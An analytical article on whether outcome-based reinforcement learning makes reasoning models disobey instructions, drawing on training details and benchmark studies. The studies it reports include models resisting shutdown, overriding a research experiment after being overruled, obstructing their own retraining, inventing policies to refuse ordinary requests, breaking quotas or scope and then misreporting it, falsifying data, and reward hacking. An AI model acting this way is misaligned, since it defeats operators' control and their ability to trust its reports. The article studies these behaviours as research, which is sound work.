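# Does Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning Make Reasoning Models Less Compliant?

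## What is being claimed about how reasoning models are trained?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought, often many pages, before it gives an answer or takes an action. OpenAI released a preview of the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Developers make these models largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this RL is outcome-based, meaning the grader checks only the final result, such as whether a numerical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and ignores how the model reached it. Researchers also call this RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

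In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed that reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems makes models less obedient. It had given several models easy maths problems and told them to allow their machine to shut down if a notice came. In some runs (7 out of 100 for OpenAI's o3), the model disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Palisade suggested that during this training "developers may inadvertently reward models more for circumventing obstacles than for perfectly following instructions," as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*.

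This is a hedged statement with a factual part and a causal part. The factual part is that o3 went through heavy RL on maths and code and that the reward tracked results. The causal part is that this training led the model to override an instruction it could easily have followed. Palisade tested finished models from outside and saw none of the training, so even the factual part was an inference, though a reasonable one. Four other explanations compete with it:

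- OpenAI may have given its models different safety training from its competitors'.
- More able models, or models that think for longer, may be better at finding a way round any barrier.
- Models may have learned to cheat on badly checked coding tasks and carried the habit over to other rules.
- The instructions in the tests may have left it unclear which order came first.

The cheating explanation also runs through RL, but it blames faulty tests and not the rewarding of results as such.

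### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with a different signal of what counts as good output. The usual textbook order runs from pretraining to safety training, but real pipelines mix and repeat the stages.

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each prediction is checked against the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's method, which started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Nothing in pretraining marks an instruction as something to obey, so the model learns to continue it like any other text.

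Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. The model learns to follow instructions by imitating examples that follow them.

The next stage is RL from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, developers train a second network (a reward model) to predict which response people would prefer, and the main model learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. The score reflects an opinion of the whole response, and obedience can raise it directly. DeepSeek used a language model as the judge instead of people. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of its paper published in *Nature*, includes the judging prompt. The prompt defines a helpful answer as one that responds correctly or follows the instructions,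 and it ranks asking for clarification above guessing when the user's wording is ambiguous.

Outcome-based RL rewards answers that pass a check instead of relying on opinion. Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that DeepSeek's model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This method only works for tasks whose answers a program can verify, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set. It also provides very little feedback, since the model receives a single number for up to 65,536 tokens of reasoning.

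Safety post-training aims to make models harmless, honest and obedient to the right people in the right order, and companies use different training signals for it. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. For o3, OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which TechTarget describes as supervised fine-tuning on reasoning about written safety specifications, followed by a further phase of RL. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that OpenAI also collected examples of conflicting messages and supervised o1 to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. This conflict training is the stage closest to the behaviour Palisade tested, since safety labels on chat responses are weak evidence of whether a model will leave a file alone when told to.

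### One step of outcome-based RL

In DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, the current model writes a group of separate attempts at each question. DeepSeek used 16. A rule-based grader then scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with a reference answer for maths problems, or by running the code against test cases for programming problems. A minor rule checks that the model has put its reasoning inside the required tags.

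The raw score then becomes a relative one. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, how far the attempt lies above or below the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Take a maths problem whose answer is 12, and a group of four attempts:

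| Attempt | What the model wrote | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound derivation, answer 12 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Algebra slip, answer 15 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Faulty derivation, lucky answer 12 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | No answer before the length limit | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The update then raises the probability of token sequences with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Attempt 3 gets the same push as attempt 1.

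Suppose instead that only attempt 3 had reached 12. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so attempt 3 has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly the update reinforces it, regardless of how the model reached it. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Any part of the reward that every attempt earns also has no effect. For example, giving all four an extra point for correct tags does not change the advantages.

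The algorithm has two limits on how much the model changes. It caps the credit an attempt can earn from a shift in its probability, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty constrained the model only loosely in DeepSeek's run, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. With 16 attempts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, the run produced about 5.3 million scored attempts.

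The formula has no term for obedience, so an instruction affects the update only when following or ignoring it changes the reward. For example, a model that fails to put its answer in the specified box scores nothing, so this training does teach the model to follow the instructions that the grader checks. Breaking any other instruction doesn't change the reward if the result is the same, and training favours breaking it only where doing so makes success more likely. Palisade's hypothesis requires that such cases occurred in training, and often enough to matter.

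### DeepSeek-R1 as the documented case

Few developers have described their RL in enough detail to check these claims against a real model. DeepSeek has, and it trained two models whose differences make them useful to compare.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from pretraining to outcome-based RL without supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Guo and colleagues based its reward only on correctness and format. They didn't use reward models for the reasoning tasks, because they had seen that models learn to exploit these during large-scale RL. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. Its responses also grew longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. They were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

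DeepSeek-R1, the model the company released for general use, went through a longer pipeline:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, and a further reward for staying in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions, most of them written by the model from the previous stage, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
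4. A second RL stage of 1,700 steps, in which general instructions and the preference-based rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness came in only for the last 400.

DeepSeek kept preference training short in the last stage because it trusted the rule-based reward but not the preference reward, which came from a helpfulness reward model. When the researchers ran RL on that model for longer, the reward score kept climbing while performance on competitive programming fell. This is reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

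Accounts disagree about which model the third, supervised stage started from, which matters for tracing a behaviour back to RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the stage as continuing from the model that had just been through RL. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek's researchers write that they fine-tuned the base model again. If so, anything learned in the first RL stage reached the final model only through imitation of solutions the RL-trained model had written.

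Guo and colleagues tested the model at each stage. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its output.

| Model | Latest training stage | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone, on the base model | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | First RL stage | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Large supervised fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
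| R1 | Second RL stage | 83.3 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero started from a base model with no instruction training, so RL had little instruction-following ability to damage, and its score of 46.6 is poor evidence that RL did harm. The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is more informative. The researchers applied outcome-based RL to a model that already followed instructions fairly well, and its score hardly moved while its mathematical accuracy rose by 15 points. This is mild evidence against the idea that rewarding results generally makes models less obedient. It is only mild because IF-Eval tests instructions such as using a given format, which don't interfere with the model's task, whereas Palisade's case involves an instruction that conflicts with finishing the task.

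DeepSeek-R1 is also an imperfect stand-in for o3 because it could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, according to Guo and colleagues. They also write that they had applied little large-scale RL to software engineering because the tests took too long to run. A model working in a live computer environment has more obstacles to get round, such as file permissions, time limits and scripts, than one writing out a solution to a maths problem.

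### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI confirms the outline. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a large-scale RL algorithm that teaches o1 to use its chain of thought, and reports that performance improves with more RL. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports, in discussing the scaling of RL, another tenfold increase in training compute for o3. It adds that both models learned to use tools through RL and that OpenAI completely rebuilt its safety training data for them. The tool training is the disclosure most favourable to Palisade's account, because it puts o3 in the kind of setting where a workaround is possible.

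OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the matter: the list of RL tasks, the share of maths and code among them, how much correctness counted relative to other rewards, and whether breaking an instruction during a task ever lowered the model's reward. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists three broad categories of training data: public material, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on openness, quotes that passage and scores the company 0 on how it acquires its data.

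OpenAI wants to be able to read the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and argued in 2024 that it could do so only if it didn't train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. DeepSeek's safety reward model, by contrast, scores the reasoning together with the final summary. Neither choice determines how a model's actions are rewarded, since a grader can score them separately from the reasoning.

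Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a second suspected case. Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models 'sabotaged a shutdown mechanism' despite commands to the contrary* linked Palisade's explanation to that model's excessive focus on passing tests, which it treated as a side effect of the same kind of RL. Anthropic has not published the task mix or reward weights used to train Claude 3.7 either. The parallel is suggestive, but a model that games a test has not necessarily disobeyed an instruction.

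### Training and thinking time

The label "reasoning model" covers two things that could each affect obedience: the RL a model went through in training and the length of its thinking when someone uses it. OpenAI's first o1 results plotted accuracy against each separately, and it rose with both. The two usually increase together, as in R1-Zero, whose responses lengthened during RL, but developers can vary them independently. DeepSeek made smaller "distilled" models by fine-tuning existing ones on the 800,000 samples from its pipeline. They write long chains of thought although DeepSeek did no RL on them. OpenAI's models have a "reasoning effort" setting and Claude 3.7 lets the user switch extended thinking on or off, so the same trained network can think for longer or shorter. A finding that reasoning models disobey more than ordinary chat models does not by itself show whether the RL or the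 longer thinking is responsible.

### What counts as noncompliance

For Palisade's hypothesis, noncompliance means acting against a clear instruction from a user or an operator, the person or company that deploys the model and sets its rules. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives an example from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to modify the quota. It raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about this later, it claimed to have stayed within the limit.

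Open refusal to do something harmful is a different behaviour, because the user can see that the model has declined. OpenAI scores refusal and instruction-following separately, and the results can differ. In nearly every category of the standard refusal test, o4-mini gave safe responses at least 96% of the time, but it followed the right message in only 68% of conflicts between system and developer instructions. A mistaken refusal is a borderline case. OpenAI found that o1 declined to write a university study plan because it had invented a policy against doing so, which frustrates the user but hides nothing from them.

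Errors do not count either. A model that writes 210 words when the limit was 200 has probably miscounted, and much of R1-Zero's poor IF-Eval score is likely to come from such errors. Misunderstandings, where the model acts on a reasonable but unintended reading of an instruction, also do not count. They are the hardest to tell from defiance, because a task and a restriction can both look like orders, and a model that puts the task first may have misjudged the priority without defying anyone. OpenAI hides its models' raw chains of thought from users, so outside testers have to distinguish mistakes from overrides by what the model does and how its actions change when the instruction is reworded.

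## Do reasoning models break instructions more often?

Some reasoning models break instructions more often, while others in the same tests follow them every time. The evidence covers three kinds of instruction: orders to stop, rules that get in the way of a target, and ordinary requests about length and format.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade ran two versions of its shutdown test 100 times each per model and counted the runs in which the model interfered with the shutdown. In one version, the prompt gave no guidance about a shutdown, and in the other, it told the model to "allow yourself to be shut down".

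Without the instruction, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 runs. With it, o3 interfered in 7 runs, codex-mini (an OpenAI model for coding) in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the instruction every time. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 3 never interfered, with or without the instruction.

The figure of 79 does not measure noncompliance, because the model had not been told to allow a shutdown, however unwelcome its interference was. The instruction removed most of the interference, and o3 obeyed it 93 times out of 100. The remaining 7% needs explaining, since the instruction was easy to follow and the task was trivial.

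A hundred runs are too few to measure such small rates precisely. A model that interfered 3% of the time would show no interference in about one of every twenty sets of 100 runs, so the test can't show that o4-mini, with 1 case, interferes more often than Claude, with 0. o3 and codex-mini could also have the same underlying rate. The rates also changed when Palisade reworded the instruction or placed it in the system prompt.

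In these tests, only OpenAI models disobeyed. All three that did were reasoning models, which is why the results looked like evidence about reasoning training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and it never disobeyed.

### Breaking rules to hit a target

Shutdown is an unusual instruction. More often, an operator sets a target that the model can't hit within the operator's rules. ODCV-Bench, named for outcome-driven constraint violations, tests this case. Each of its 40 scenarios places a model in a simulated workplace with a command line and ties its performance to a target. In one, the model prepares a journal submission and has to check whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds. Every scenario has a "mandated" version, which orders the model to achieve the result, and an "incentivized" version, which only makes success depend on it. Four language models score each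 run for severity from 0 to 5, and a run with a median score of 3 or more counts as misaligned.

Across 12 models, the share of misaligned runs ranged from 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. It was 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models had rates of 25% or above, and newer versions did not reliably have lower rates than their predecessors.

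Not all of these runs are noncompliance in the sense used here. The rules in question are ethical, legal and safety constraints, which the operator may not have spelled out. In the mandated version, a model that falsifies a result is also doing what its operator demanded. Of the 473 scenario pairs, 50 produced misbehaviour only in the mandated version and 30 only in the incentivized version. Those 30 cases are closer to Palisade's concern, because nobody ordered the model to get the result by any means necessary.

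Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain most of the failures. When the researchers later asked each model to assess its own misaligned runs, it judged them unethical 61% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, though it may not have noticed the problem while working. Behaviour also depended heavily on context, as models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing the journal submission but misbehaved in only 4.5% of runs on a nearly identical task for a grant renewal. The four judges were among the 12 models under test, and no person checked their scores, although any two judges agreed at least 86% of the time on whether a run was misaligned.

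*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) fits the definition of noncompliance better, because its prompts name the forbidden action. The researchers gave each model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The prompt forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the fault was in the underlying system, not in how it had called the tool. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages about deadlines, money or the agent's own replacement, which grew more urgent and came from more senior senders. They built 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or preserving itself) and ran each under six kinds of pressure.

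A model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the forbidden tool at least once. At full pressure, the average score was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. Sehwag and colleagues cite o3 as their example of a model with a low propensity to use forbidden tools. Before any pressure messages, o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of tasks, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, used it in about 57.8%.

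These scores depend heavily on the test's design. The safe tool never works, so on each of up to 156 turns a model can only break the rule, keep trying or give up. A single lapse counts as a failure, so the score measures whether a model eventually breaks the rule and is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's description and the warnings stayed the same. Yet when the researchers asked, models said the forbidden tools were unsafe more than 99% of the time.

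### Simulated deployments in summer 2026

The agent tests so far are based on the assumption that a model breaks rules to finish its task. Some newer simulations show models overriding an operator for other reasons. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog, reports simulations of models from six developers. The simulations used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays out a scenario for the model under test, with 20 runs per model in each agent scenario.

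In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection, but the project lead has decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Of the 11 other models, only Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, and it did so once. Open but unauthorised interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

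The models obstructed their assigned task, apparently because they objected to it on moral grounds. We would not expect this if outcome-based RL had given them a drive to finish the task. Disobedience of this kind needs a different explanation, such as values acquired in safety post-training or from pretraining text.

A second scenario tests for the opposite failure, too much obedience. The user is a company founder who wants to hide a payment he made to himself, and Lynch and colleagues counted how often the model altered company records in a way that could conceal it. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Grok 4.3 altered the records in 19 of 20 runs and interfered with the research project in only 3, so it largely did what it was told in both scenarios.

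Four models took both of these scenarios as well as ODCV-Bench:

| Model | ODCV-Bench, misaligned runs | Unauthorised interference | Tampering with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The four models rank in the same order on ODCV-Bench and on unauthorised interference, which suggests that some models are generally more prone to breaking rules. Four models are too few to establish this, and the estimated rates are imprecise. GPT-5.5's 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these figures, partly because they refined the scenarios against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's output also mentioned that the situation might be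 a test in 12 of its 20 research runs.

Claude models do worst in a third experiment, where a model has to label whether another model followed its operator's instructions in a transcript. In every transcript the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt added that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that the opposite label would be penalised, its error rate was 3.3%. With the first wording, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The researchers had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between companies is unfair to Claude. But the difference between Opus 4.8's two error rates is large, and only the stated consequence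 of the label had changed.

### Length, format and stated limits

Unlike most agent tests, tests of ordinary instructions have compared reasoning models with closely related conventional models. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model from the same family. It used IFEval, a test of simple, checkable instructions that DeepSeek also ran on R1, and ComplexBench, which combines several dependent instructions.

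| Model | Reasoning | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 90.6 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 90.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 85.2 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 83.3 | 71.1 |

The reasoning version scored lower in all four comparisons, but the largest difference was 1.9 points. The researchers acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, since a reasoning model may also have gone through other training stages.

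The gaps are much larger for DeepSeek's small distilled models. On IFEval, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 30.9, against 63.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model of the same size and family. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 16.8, against 35.9 for its conventional counterpart. These models learned only by imitation, so outcome-based rewards cannot have directly damaged their instruction-following. DeepSeek also did not build them from the Instruct models, so part of the gap may reflect instruction training that the distilled models never had.

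Li and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse, and Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0. The researchers read individual cases and found that reasoning helped models produce valid structured data or use a rare letter the required number of times. It hurt when a model focused on planning the content and neglected a word limit, or added a helpful explanation to an answer that was supposed to contain nothing else. Most of these failures look like errors rather than decisions to override the user.

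In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models as well as testing them. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one, two or three instructions to each of 420 maths problems, such as to answer in under 500 words, avoid commas or end with an exact phrase. An answer passes only if a program finds that it follows every instruction. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested passed 50.71% of the time.

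In the training experiment, the researchers trained four Qwen models with either supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning or outcome-based RL. The table gives the percentage of MathIF answers that passed.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating reasoning | After outcome-based RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 9.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 10.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 8.33 |
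| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 7.85 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training models for intelligence often makes them less obedient. The table gives this limited support. Instruction-following fell after RL in all four models, by 2, 23, 4 and 8 answers out of 420. Only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than chance would produce. Imitation reduced instruction-following more than RL did in three of the four models. The starting models also passed so rarely that their scores had little room to fall. A small extra reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer brought Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score back up to 14.52%.

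In another experiment, the researchers applied outcome-based RL to a model that had already learned to reason by imitation, and varied the limit on response length. The model's score started at 17.14%. It rose to 19.05% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.29% with a limit of about 8,000. The model was rewarded for correct answers in both cases, so outcome-based RL alone did not determine whether it became more or less obedient.

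Reasoning models do worst at following instructions about their own reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford University, tested whether open models would follow instructions about the language, format or length of their chain of thought. The best model complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance fell as the tasks got harder. This is weak evidence of a general problem with obedience, because conventional models have no separate chain of thought to compare, and developers may deliberately avoid training on the chain of thought, as OpenAI has argued they should.

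### Where the models of late 2026 stand

The most recent evidence concerns whether OpenAI's newest models stay within limits on what an agent may access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 carried out none, though in a smaller set of tests.

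In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets even though its instructions ruled out anything not listed. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. This is hard to explain as a misreading of the instructions. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

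OpenAI then found a similar problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also told users what it had done less accurately than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

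The same model had shown less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a hard task is done. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Palisade suggested a similar trade-off, in which persistence and overreach rise together. This similarity does not show that outcome-based RL caused either change. OpenAI still plans to investigate what caused the regression. The press accounts draw on a single Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates.

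### Differences between models and between tests

Two of the best-known reasoning models of 2025 had opposite results on two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed Palisade's shutdown instruction in every run but used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of PropensityBench tasks. OpenAI's o3 disobeyed Palisade's instruction but was the low-propensity example in PropensityBench. This suggests that reasoning training doesn't make models uniformly disobedient, since the same models would then tend to fail both tests.

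The agent tests also include few conventional models for comparison. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had misaligned behavior in about one in six ODCV-Bench runs. That rate was lower than for ten of the other models but higher than for Claude Opus 4.7, a reasoning model with no misaligned runs. The results therefore show large differences between models, up to 63 percentage points on one benchmark, but they don't show a uniform gap between reasoning models and the rest.

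## What can comparisons of released models tell us about the cause?

Gaps of up to 63 points between released models are consistent with Palisade's hypothesis, but they are equally consistent with competing explanations. The causal question is how a model's noncompliance would differ if its developer had used less outcome-based RL but otherwise trained it the same way.

Let $N(d, c)$ be the share of runs in which a model disobeys on some fixed test, where $d$ is its dose of outcome-based RL and $c$ stands for all the other choices. The effect of raising the dose from $d_0$ to $d_1$ is

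$$N(d_1, c) - N(d_0, c)$$

Outside testers can measure $N(d_1, c)$ for o3. Measuring $N(d_0, c)$ would require a version of o3 trained with less RL but otherwise identically, and OpenAI has not released one. Comparing o3 with Claude instead changes both $d$ and $c$, so the result mixes their effects, and more test runs will not separate them.

"Every other choice" refers to the developer's decisions, not the effects of the RL. If more RL makes a model more capable, and more capable models are better at getting around barriers, the extra noncompliance is still an effect of the RL. But the mechanism differs from the one Palisade proposed, in which training rewards the overriding itself. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires varying what the RL rewards as well as how much RL is used.

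### What changes along with the RL

The broadest difference between released models is the developer, since each company has its own graders and its own written rules for how a model should behave. The base models also differ in size and pretraining text. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ODCV-Bench, found within two model families that size alone can shift results in either direction. In 12.5% of paired runs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b misbehaved and the smaller gpt-oss-20b did not, while the reverse happened in 5%. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6, only the smaller model misbehaved in 16.2% of paired runs, and only the larger one did in 1.2%.

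Safety training and training tasks also vary between models. A billion tokens of arithmetic and a billion tokens of coding tasks with poor tests use about the same compute but could teach very different habits. Tool training differs as well, since o3 had it and DeepSeek-R1 did not. Later models tend to have had more RL, but they were also trained with newer safety methods, and their pretraining text may describe how earlier models misbehaved.

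### An invented example with two labs

Suppose two labs have each released two models. All the numbers here are made up.

| Lab | Model | RL dose | Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Older | 8 | 40% |
| X | Newer | 10 | 40% |
| Y | Older | 2 | 5% |
| Y | Newer | 4 | 5% |

If we pool the four models and fit a straight line, noncompliance rises steeply, by 5.25 percentage points per unit of dose, and the line accounts for 90% of the variation between the models. The average dose is 6 and the average noncompliance is 22.5%. If we multiply each model's difference from the average dose by its difference from the average noncompliance, the products add up to 210. The squared dose differences add up to 40, and dividing 210 by 40 gives the slope of 5.25.

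The slope within each lab is zero. The pooled line implies a 10.5-point increase when Lab Y went from 2 to 4, but there was none.

The most natural explanation is that the whole 35-point gap comes from something other than RL that differs between the labs, such as safety training. RL could also explain the whole gap if noncompliance jumps from 5% to 40% at a threshold dose between 4 and 8, with each lab's models on a flat part of the curve. Or Lab X's extra RL could have added 10 points while better safety training removed 10. Lab X has not made a model with a dose of 3, which would help separate the first two explanations. Its noncompliance should be about 40% if the gap comes purely from a difference between labs, and about 5% if it comes from a threshold.

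*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document. Without any added pressure to finish, six models broke the rule in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six, including both DeepSeek models, broke it in 0.5% to 6.2%. If the high group happened to have had more RL, a line fitted to rule-breaking against amount of RL would look like convincing evidence that RL makes models less compliant, even though the two groups could differ in many other ways.

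The gap also depends on where the rule appears. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the high group broke it in only 1.5% to 17.0% of runs. Any explanation of the gap has to account for why the groups differ mainly on rules the model finds for itself.

### How much RL did these models get?

Even a flawed comparison requires knowing how much compute each model's reinforcement learning used, and developers have published very few of these figures. The research group Epoch AI collected what figures it could in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, measuring compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with figures from DeepSeek and xAI.

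| Model | RL compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Unknown | No disclosure |
| o3 | About 10 times o1's | A chart OpenAI showed at launch |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP, $1 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 GPU-hours, $294,000 | DeepSeek's disclosure |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ FLOP | GPU-hours Nvidia published |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Step counts and a guessed response length |
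| Grok 4 | 10 times Grok 3's | xAI's statement at launch |

The tenfold figure for o3 is an interpretation, because OpenAI's presenters did not say what the chart's horizontal axis measured. Epoch AI takes it to be RL compute because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on the AIME maths competition with about 10,000 times less compute than o3. If the axis showed total training compute, a model with so little would be very unlikely to score that high.

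Outside estimates of a model's training can be far off even for DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented reasoning model of its generation and a rare case where they can be checked against a disclosure. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for the R1-Zero run, 41,000 for the later R1 training and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data, all priced at $2 an hour. The total is less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI also estimated that the RL generated about 2 trillion tokens, but R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million attempts, at no more than 65,536 tokens each, could have produced at most about 350 billion. The later stages add to that, but they took less than half as many GPU-hours, so the token estimate is probably several times too high.

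The Nvidia and Microsoft models show that a model can reason well with little RL of its own. Both developers first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by another reasoning model, which was DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft. A model trained this way could pick up habits that the other model had acquired through RL, and the amount of RL it received itself would not reflect that.

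The RL compute of later models is no easier to compare. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's claim that Grok 4's RL used ten times the compute of Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million GPU-hours and cost $490 million, based partly on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3. That total includes pretraining, so it can't be compared with DeepSeek's 147,000. Epoch AI also argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, partly because OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release quickly, but we can infer little from this about how much of the compute went to RL.

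The most useful disclosure may come from the coding company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model while keeping the same pretrained base. If so, testing Composer 1.5 against its predecessor would compare two models with the same base but very different amounts of RL. None of the noncompliance tests described so far includes either model.

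### Which comparisons deserve more weight?

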